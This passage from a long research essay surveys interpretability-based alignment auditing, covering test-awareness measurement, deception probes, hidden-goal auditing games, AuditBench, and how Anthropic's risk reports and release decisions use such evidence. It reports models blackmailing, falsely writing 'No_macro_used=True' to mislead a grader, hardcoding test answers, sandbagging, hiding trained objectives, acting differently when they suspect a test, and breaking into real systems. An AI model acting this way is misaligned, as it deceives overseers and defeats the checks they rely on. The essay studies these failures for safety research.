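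The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose that one description in a thousand wrongly suggests a test, and that these errors are independent. With 50 descriptions per transcript, the method would wrongly flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts. With 200, it would flag about 18%. The researchers call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time.

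The method can also find less awareness than the model states in writing, as it did in the blackmail scenario. The model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample could easily miss it. But even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't show the suspicion.

The researchers checked the figures indirectly by changing things that should make the model more or less suspicious and seeing whether the figures changed as expected. They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. For instance, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The researchers also told the model in one prompt that it was being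 tested, left this out of a matched prompt, and took the difference between its activations on the two. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness.

The rewritten prompts are a better check than steering. Steering directly changes the activations that the autoencoder reads, so the descriptions might change even if the steering direction had little to do with the model's beliefs. A rewritten prompt affects the activations only through the model's own processing. But rewriting also removes the exam format, and the descriptions may have reflected that format more than any belief about being tested.

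The blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 gives separate evidence that recognising a test affects what a model does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a version in which researchers suppressed this recognition by removing the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It still usually refused to blackmail anyone, and gave ethical reasons.

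### Why there is no ground truth for a model's belief

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's practical definition of belief, under which a system believes something to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Beliefs and desires together predict actions, so someone who knows what an animal wants can often infer what it believes from what it does. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, and many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour.

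A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini instructions saying that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Getting Gemini to say otherwise under normal questioning was very hard, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said it was Qwen. When prompts instead cast Gemini as a character in an unlikely scenario, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

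A person's actions can reveal a lie. Someone who says a safe is empty but keeps checking its lock probably believes there is something inside. A chatbot that contradicts itself across two conversations has only produced two pieces of text, and it isn't obvious which reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that models working as agents may be easier to study, because they take more actions that could contradict what they say. Reading a model's activations doesn't remove the problem, since the model can represent an idea that it is only considering or that it attributes to someone else.

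### Deception probes and their scores

A probe for deception needs labelled examples, so all of this uncertainty applies to it too. Researchers usually get the deceptive examples by instructing or pressuring a model to lie. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used deceptive and honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason. They also found many directions that encoded deception, from 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in larger ones, so a model may have no single "deception" direction.

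Probes have done much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on. Researchers often score them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Aletheia's Quest contest in July 2026, 19 teams competed to build lie detectors for three families of open models. The three baseline probes that read the models' activations averaged between 0.57 and 0.64. On one dataset, the same type of probe scored 0.95 for Qwen and 0.48 for Nemotron.

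The research group EleutherAI scored 0.945 in the contest, but mostly by having a second model read the transcripts. Its version without access to the suspect model's internals scored 0.926. After the contest, the group tested five of its own probes on a wider range of lies. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, saw a similar drop with a different kind of detector. They trained language models to say whether they had just lied. The AUROC was 0.95 for types of lie in the training data but only 0.70–0.75 for other types, barely better than asking the models without any extra training. The detectors seemed to learn the surface form of the examples. One trained on false claims of inability in one task could also recognise deliberately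 bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in a role. Detectors tested on Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set, had also failed to generalise across types of lie.

A detector may score well without identifying what a model believes. EleutherAI collected 120 trivia questions, half of which a model reliably got right and half reliably wrong, and paired each with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. AI judges that saw only these transcripts still separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. The judges had apparently used their own knowledge to infer which questions a model could probably answer. This would help much less against a model that knew more than its judge.

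*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that detectors using a model's internals are more promising because methods that read only text have structural limitations. EleutherAI also doubts that anyone can detect lies robustly without looking inside the model. This may well be true of models that hide their intentions skilfully, but the contest offers little evidence for it, since nearly all the detection came from reading the text.

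### Why a working detector would be hard to recognise

Developers most want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. According to Smith and colleagues, researchers have too few examples they can confidently label as strategic deception to test whether a detector works on it. For instance, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name, much as an opossum plays dead when threatened.

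Roleplay makes labelling harder still. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. In another test, a user asked a question and said the right answer would help them make a biological weapon. Google's Gemma model gave a wrong answer, then told the user it was deliberately trying to disrupt their plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal this.

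Labels like these can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a test set has 50 honest answers and 50 labelled deceptive, but the model was only playing a part in 20 of those labelled deceptive. A perfect detector of strategic deception would disagree with those 20 labels and score 80% on accuracy. A detector that flagged every false statement would score 100%, so a developer would choose it.

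The clearest labels for deception come from models that write out their intention to deceive in their chain of thought. But a probe trained on these examples may learn to detect the written intention, and fail on a model that deceives without writing it down. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model so that they know what it believes, but they then have to check that the training worked, which raises the same questions about how to tell what the model believes.

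Smith and colleagues leave open whether a detector trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones, but they argue that developers need evidence that it does before they pause a release because of it. They also note that strategic deception may not have one internal cause. Similarly, a chess program can often play a particular kind of attack without having any component that represents that attack, because its search picks each move separately. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* makes the general point that researchers need to work out how descriptions of a model's intentions relate to descriptions of its mechanisms.

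### What a reading supports about a plan

Rhyme planning is easier to establish than deception because anyone can see which word ended the line. Researchers can say that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line, and that this helped determine what it wrote, without deciding whether the model wanted to write about a rabbit. To call a false answer a plan to deceive, they would need to know something about the answer's purpose.

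When a reading suggests deception, its timing can help show whether the model planned to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which a user told Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not earlier. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, and didn't take the descriptions as evidence that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

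The evidence of intent was stronger in an episode from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros (short routines that automate a task), but it used one anyway and put "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader. The model's behaviour supported that interpretation, because the line was false and had no obvious innocent use. To show that the model wrote the line to mislead the grader, researchers would still have to change its representation of that aim, as they did with the rhyme, and see whether the line disappeared.

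Finding no sign of a plan is much weaker evidence than finding one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers had a model continue a passage whose lines had a fixed width. The model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have used some information about their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that required a count. They warn that the lens might also miss a harmful behaviour if the model had practised it enough.

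## Whether inspection can find a hidden goal

The rhyme and the false "No_macro_used=True" line were evidence of plans within single episodes. A goal, by contrast, shapes what a model does across many situations, including ones that were not in its training. If the model that wrote the false line also padded its essays and hid its mistakes whenever it predicted that a grader would reward this, pleasing graders would be a good candidate for its goal.

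### Why a goal need not be one feature

A goal that matters only in some situations may leave no trace in a model's activations in other situations. A goal might also consist of many learned tendencies that favour the same outcome, without the model representing that outcome. Some misbehaviour may not come from a goal at all. *The Hot Mess of AI*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, asks whether failing AI systems will systematically pursue unintended goals or just take nonsensical actions.

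A goal spread across many neurons might still be readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. However, researchers searching for an unknown goal don't know what to look for, as they do when studying a fact. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small forum study of a model trained to hide its objective, found dozens of features that separated hiding from confessing. Some came from the training, and others were existing language patterns that the training had strengthened.

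### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku without knowing what fault the researchers had planted. The model's hidden goal was to get high scores from reward models, which score answers in place of human raters during reinforcement learning.

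The researchers had first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The five held-out biases help to distinguish a goal from a set of habits. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on five more that were only described in its training data, whereas a model whose goal was to score well with reward models would. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, ran this test on a Llama model trained in a similar way. When they trained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, it also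 exploited the held-out biases more. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not generalise in this way.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They used several techniques, including inspecting sparse autoencoder features, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success at this task relied crucially on access to the training data. The autoencoder itself had been trained on the invented documents.

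Methods that used only the model's text revealed less. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, it mentioned reward-model bias in 1.2% of samples. When they had it continue a third-person account of an assistant's strange behaviour, the rate was 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero after the researchers trained the model more thoroughly against revealing its goal.

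Sheshadri and colleagues then tried an ordinary autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. One feature was active when the model gave unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged users to vote, and also when it read about the Oxford study. This is quite close to a single readable sign of a goal, but in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. The researchers also knew which biases to look for, and they aren't sure the feature would have helped a team that didn't. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model stopped exploiting all the biases, including the five held-out ones.

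### Automated investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave the same game to AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may win less often with an unfamiliar model.

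Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But the agents failed when their autoencoder was trained on text that didn't include the invented documents. This suggests the autoencoder might have been mostly a complicated way to search those documents.

In the 2026 rerun, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original game. An investigator won if its report established that the target had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. Investigators with the natural language autoencoder could win without access to any training data, and won more often than the baselines. In a typical win, the investigator got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description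 of this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any configuration. It revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The natural language autoencoder also helped investigators who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the pretraining text. Investigators with only the pretraining text did better than those with all the data. They searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, while those with all the data looked mainly at the later stages of training.

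The new tool started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. A developer auditing its own model could do the same. Choosing the layer may be harder. The tool worked at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor with no earlier research to guide the choice could easily pick the wrong layer.

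This goal was also unusually easy to describe because the invented study included a name and a written explanation for it, which a goal that arose by accident would probably lack.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one target model may depend on its peculiarities, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Some behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, could plausibly be goals, while others, such as flattery, are closer to habits.

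Claude Haiku 4.5 was the investigator. It ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most successful tools used another model to write many varied prompts, rather than inspecting the target's internals. The best of these tools had the target continue raw text, and with it the investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time.

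Inspection helped with the easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five inspection tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

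The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. Chatting with the model exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts, sparse autoencoders in 8, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, in 14. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and no inspection tool helped find this. Having the model write users' messages exposed it in 14 of 16 attempts, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

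Tools could also reveal good evidence that the investigator didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may use the tools better. But allowing ten guesses makes the audits look more useful than they would be to a developer, who wouldn't know which guess was right.

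### Self-reports and changed neurons

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own hidden behaviours. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced introspection adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that make a finished model report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. According to Anthropic, the method also works on models that learned their behaviours in very different ways. This could spare an investigator much of the guessing that went wrong in AuditBench. But researchers can only train a model to give correct reports about behaviours they already know, and success with those doesn't show that it would report an aim nobody knew about. The false confessions in AuditBench are another reason to check a model's reports by testing its behaviour.

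In the second part of their November 2026 work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They studied models with hidden triggers, models with emergent misalignment, and models that picked up traits from another model through hidden signals in their training data. They used the comparisons to build auditing methods that look for the learned behaviour in the weights, and found that neurons helped an auditor identify hidden behaviours. An auditor working from the weights doesn't first have to find a prompt that brings out the behaviour, which is a large advantage if a hidden goal rarely affects what the model does.

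Finding a hidden goal by comparing two versions of a model requires a version from before the model learned the goal. A developer can compare the finished model with its pretrained checkpoint, but the differences will include everything the model learned in between, most of it harmless. If the checkpoint already had the goal, the comparison may not reveal it.

### How the training method affects the search

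All of these tests use planted faults, and the way researchers plant a fault may make it easier to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues measured this by training 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If one was still easier to interpret than another, how often it showed the quirk was unlikely to be the reason.

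The differences were large, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the quirk, the base model and the inspection tool. Shuffling the training data had little effect in the one family of models where the researchers tried it, so the variation probably wasn't due to chance in training.

Quirks were often hard to find when the researchers included them in the model's ordinary post-training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were also hard to find in models that had learned them through distillation, or imitating another model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in distilled ones. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on artificial examples leaves traces that auditors can detect, and that distilled models avoid this because they learn the quirk from another model's normal replies.

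Mixing the planted quirk's training data with an equal amount of unrelated text didn't reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the quirk became harder to find in two, easier in two and stayed about the same in four. Researchers therefore can't assume that one simple change will make a planted quirk realistic.

These models had only about a billion parameters, and Szablewski and colleagues changed just one stage of post-training, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model with a dangerous goal. But they are a good reason to distrust a success rate measured only on faults that were planted in the same way.

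### Goals that nobody planted

An unplanned goal could develop gradually as a model is rewarded on many different tasks, and could become mixed with the model's useful abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their target models may be easier to audit than models whose faults develop more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that appear earlier in training to be harder to detect.

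Researchers can make tests more realistic by copying how a fault might arise. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a model organism and the real model acquire a fault in roughly the same way, they should represent it in roughly the same way. For example, researchers could let a model learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning and see what other aims it develops, instead of teaching it an aim from documents. They would then know less about what the auditors were supposed to find.

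An unplanned fault may not leave obvious evidence in the training data either. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) discusses traits that pass from one model to another through distillation even after researchers remove every document that obviously shows the trait. An investigator couldn't simply search for the equivalent of the Oxford study in such a case, but the paper's method could still identify a trait that researchers had planted this way.

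### What a failed search is worth

In the earlier example, an inspection that found nothing reduced the chance of deception from 10% to about 6%. If an audit that detects 22% of harmful goals, roughly the rate for AuditBench's hardest models, found nothing, it would reduce a 10% chance of a harmful goal only to about 8%, even if it never raised false alarms.

Repeating the audit helps only if later attempts can find goals that earlier ones missed. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of finding a hidden goal, 16 failures would reduce the developer's estimated probability that the model has one to about 0.2%. If the tools always found the same 22% of goals and never the rest, the estimate would stay at 8%.

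Real audits probably fall between these extremes. In AuditBench, auditing through ordinary chat revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. For a goal that nobody planted, the developer doesn't know how often an audit would find it, and can't learn this by auditing the same model again.

A failed search is stronger evidence that a model has no hidden goal if the same auditors have recently found similar goals in similar models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's actual audit this way. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and three is a small sample. An audit that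 missed half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. Researchers would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an audit misses fewer than 10% of saboteurs.

A test of whether inspection can find a hidden goal must include harmless models, so that false alarms can be detected. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors looked for models that were deliberately underperforming. One approach was to try to draw out better performance, but this sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it tended to produce false alarms.

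Much stronger evidence would come from a blind test on dozens of models as capable as the one due for release. Some would be harmless, and the others would have hidden goals acquired in several realistic ways. If auditors found nearly all of these goals and raised few false alarms, finding nothing in the model due for release would be a substantial reason to believe it had no hidden goals, at least of the kinds tested. The evidence would be even more persuasive if auditors found a goal that nobody had planted, used it to predict the model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and then changed that behaviour by altering the internal representation they had identified.

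## How findings enter decisions to release, restrict or monitor a model

No developer has published a blind test of that size on models as capable as the ones it releases. Companies still have to decide whether to release, restrict or monitor each new model. Anthropic has published the fullest record of what it saw inside its models before release. Inspecting their internals became a routine part of its release tests between Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, but it is much harder to find a release that these inspections stopped, delayed or restricted.

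### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models in Anthropic's alignment tests, but it was also better at recognising that it was being tested. It detected evaluations 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders and found features that had grown stronger during training, including ones for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Some of the apparent improvement in behaviour might therefore have come from the model recognising tests.

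Researchers checked this in the suppression experiment described earlier. When they suppressed the model's signs of suspicion, it mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to 7%.

Someone deciding whether to release the model could draw two conclusions from this result. The ordinary tests, which put the blackmail rate at zero, had made the model look safer than it was. But the model still refrained from blackmail 93% of the time after losing much of its suspicion that it was being tested, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on that suspicion. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and described its suppression experiments in the system card, but it had not said publicly what rate of misbehaviour would have been too high.

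The result didn't hold for at least one later model, where similar steering reduced written mentions of being tested but had little effect on misbehaviour. Perhaps that model's good behaviour depended less on recognising tests. The steering may instead have left the model aware enough of being tested to keep behaving well, since some written mentions remained.

### What the 43% figure counts

The number of comments a model writes about being tested can overstate or understate how often it suspects a test. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these comments than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's automated audit, but according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on its system card, this was mostly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports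 a separate estimate, based on the model's internals, that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. The share was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with great autonomy, or coming across unethical information during ordinary work. These scenarios matter most for judging whether people could lose control of a model, so the institute considers test results a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

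The figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from a stricter measure. An investigator examines each transcript from the automated audit with interpretability tools, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the internal readings show no sign of test awareness. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the signs are weak or unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score at least 6, which cheema gives as 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure and doesn't belong in this series.

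According to cheema, there is no estimate of how awareness of being tested affects behaviour, and even its prevalence is unclear. The published share leaves out transcripts with scores of 2 to 5, so the model may have suspected a test in many of the remaining 57% without acting on the suspicion.

A made-up example shows how much the missing estimate could matter. Suppose an audit finds serious misbehaviour in 20 of 1,000 transcripts, or 2%. Awareness shaped the model's choices in 430 transcripts (43%), and all 20 cases came from the other 570, a rate of 3.5%. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the 430 without that awareness, the true rate is also 3.5%. But if the 430 contained the more tempting scenarios, and the model would have misbehaved in a fifth of them, the total would be 86 + 20 = 106 cases, or 10.6%. A developer who knew only the 2% and the 43% couldn't tell whether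 the true rate was 3.5% or 10.6%.

The effect could also be the opposite, because a model that thinks nothing is real may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and it broke into real computer systems.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude did this perfectly, a figure of 43% would be harmless, but the judge would then have been unlikely to find so many choices shaped by awareness. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on a sample of the audit transcripts would give at least a rough estimate of awareness's effect. It would also check the judge, who infers from readings that awareness influenced a choice, without anyone changing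 the awareness to see whether the choice changes.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

System cards cover one model at a time. Anthropic sets out its overall case that its models won't cause a catastrophe in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. One section of the August 2026 edition covers the risk that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions there, for example by altering the results of safety research.

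The section divides the possible causes into three groups: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, severe unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each group,

expected harm = P(it exists) × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic then makes eight claims, most of them that one of these quantities is low. None is about what researchers found in a model's activations. The February edition listed "Exploratory interpretability investigations" as one part of Anthropic's argument, but the August edition has no such heading in its section on misalignment.

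Inspection still supports the case indirectly. Part of Claim 3 is that the company's alignment assessment, which includes work on model internals, would probably have caught severe, widespread misalignment. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the analysis of the model's internals takes up about 4 of the 49 pages on alignment, under a heading about the reliability of the assessment. Anthropic seems to use inspection mainly to decide how much to trust its behavioural tests.

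This can make a large difference to the conclusion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has some widespread misalignment, and that the assessment would reveal it 90% of the time if the model didn't recognise the tests. If the assessment finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 0.5%.

If test awareness halved the assessment's chance of revealing the fault, to 45%, the same clean result would leave about a 2.8% chance that the model has the fault. Anthropic claims that awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz is sceptical in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and argues that awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. Such a model would gain the most from changing its behaviour when it detects signs of a test, so measurements on well-behaved models may be a poor guide to how much awareness would affect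 its assessment.

Inspection could contribute most to Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving visible evidence. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic's evidence is that the models are bad at complex reasoning they don't write down, at keeping things out of their chains of thought, at disguising their actions, and at choosing to misbehave only on selected occasions. This evidence all comes from testing how well the models perform, and a model that recognised the tests could do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders provides some reassurance about this.

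Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The evidence for Claim 1 may soon be out of date, because the Risk Report covers models up to July 15, 2026, and the later Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning without writing out its steps.

### Why the risk rating rose

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low" in February 2026. In April, it kept that rating for Mythos Preview but said the risk was higher than for previous models. It raised the rating to "low" in its August report, and Mythos 5.1's card attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz points out that the report's claims about the models implied a very low risk by its own reasoning, and that Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution.

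Anthropic has not reported that evidence from the model's internals played any part in this change. The company found the incidents by searching transcripts, first about 141,000 and later about 481 million. It then examined Mythos 5's motives by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. An outside group with ordinary access to the model could have run this experiment, because it changed only the text the model received.

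Anthropic had some relevant internal evidence before the incidents came to light. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, says interpretability work indicated that the model knew some of its actions were transgressive but didn't always say so. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model as Mythos 5, as very low. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because a model can know that an action breaks a rule without being likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic changed the rating only after people could see the consequences.

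The awareness figures and the risk rating have not moved together since then either:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Assessed misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July | 32% | Very low (rating of Fable 5, with no new concerns) |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 35% | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 36% | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 43% | Low |

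The rating rose when the awareness figure had gone up by 3 percentage points, but stayed the same when the figure went up by another 8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to the August report for its rating. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for the newest model, though he says Anthropic's decisions about thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". A rating with so few levels can't change with every new measurement, but nobody outside the company can tell how high the awareness figure would have to go before the rating changed.

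### What outside reviewers could check

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an assessment of the August case by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the result in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*: METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

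Reviewers who have only a written report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether a feature has the right name, whether a description of an activation is accurate, or whether the researchers tried other tools that gave less comforting results. METR's agreement about the level of risk therefore does not independently confirm what Anthropic found inside its models.

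Reviewers with more access can reach a different judgement. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive non-public data with METR for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

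Outside evaluators testing a model before release have mostly worked with its text. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member, and ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on access through Anthropic's API and some information from the company. METR does not mention activations or weights when describing its evidence for either evaluation, but both evaluations assessed research ability, for which text may be enough.

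Behavioural testing alone isn't enough when a model recognises that it is being tested. Longterm Wiki reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found Opus 4.6's evaluation awareness so strong that it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment. With access to the activations, evaluators could at least try to suppress that awareness, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect to work under different terms in future.

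### Which decisions depended on a reading

In February 2026, Nanda judged that the case for a model's safety did not yet depend on inspecting its internals. One way to check is to ask whether a decision would have been different without the internal evidence.

Nothing public suggests that any of Anthropic's release decisions would have gone differently without interpretability findings. The company released Sonnet 4.5 after an experiment showed that its tests had understated misbehaviour, and it released Mythos 5.2 with the highest awareness figure in the series. These findings may have changed how confident staff were or which other tests they ran.

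Anthropic's main restrictions have other explanations. It limits access to Mythos because of possible misuse in cybersecurity and biology. It also doesn't plan to release an internal model known as Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. That would be strange if a worrying internal finding were the reason for holding it back, since the Risk Report is largely about harm from internal use. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be too specialised for release, too dangerous in other people's hands, or likely to help competitors.

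After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic changed how it contains and monitors its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Both problems had appeared in earlier system cards.

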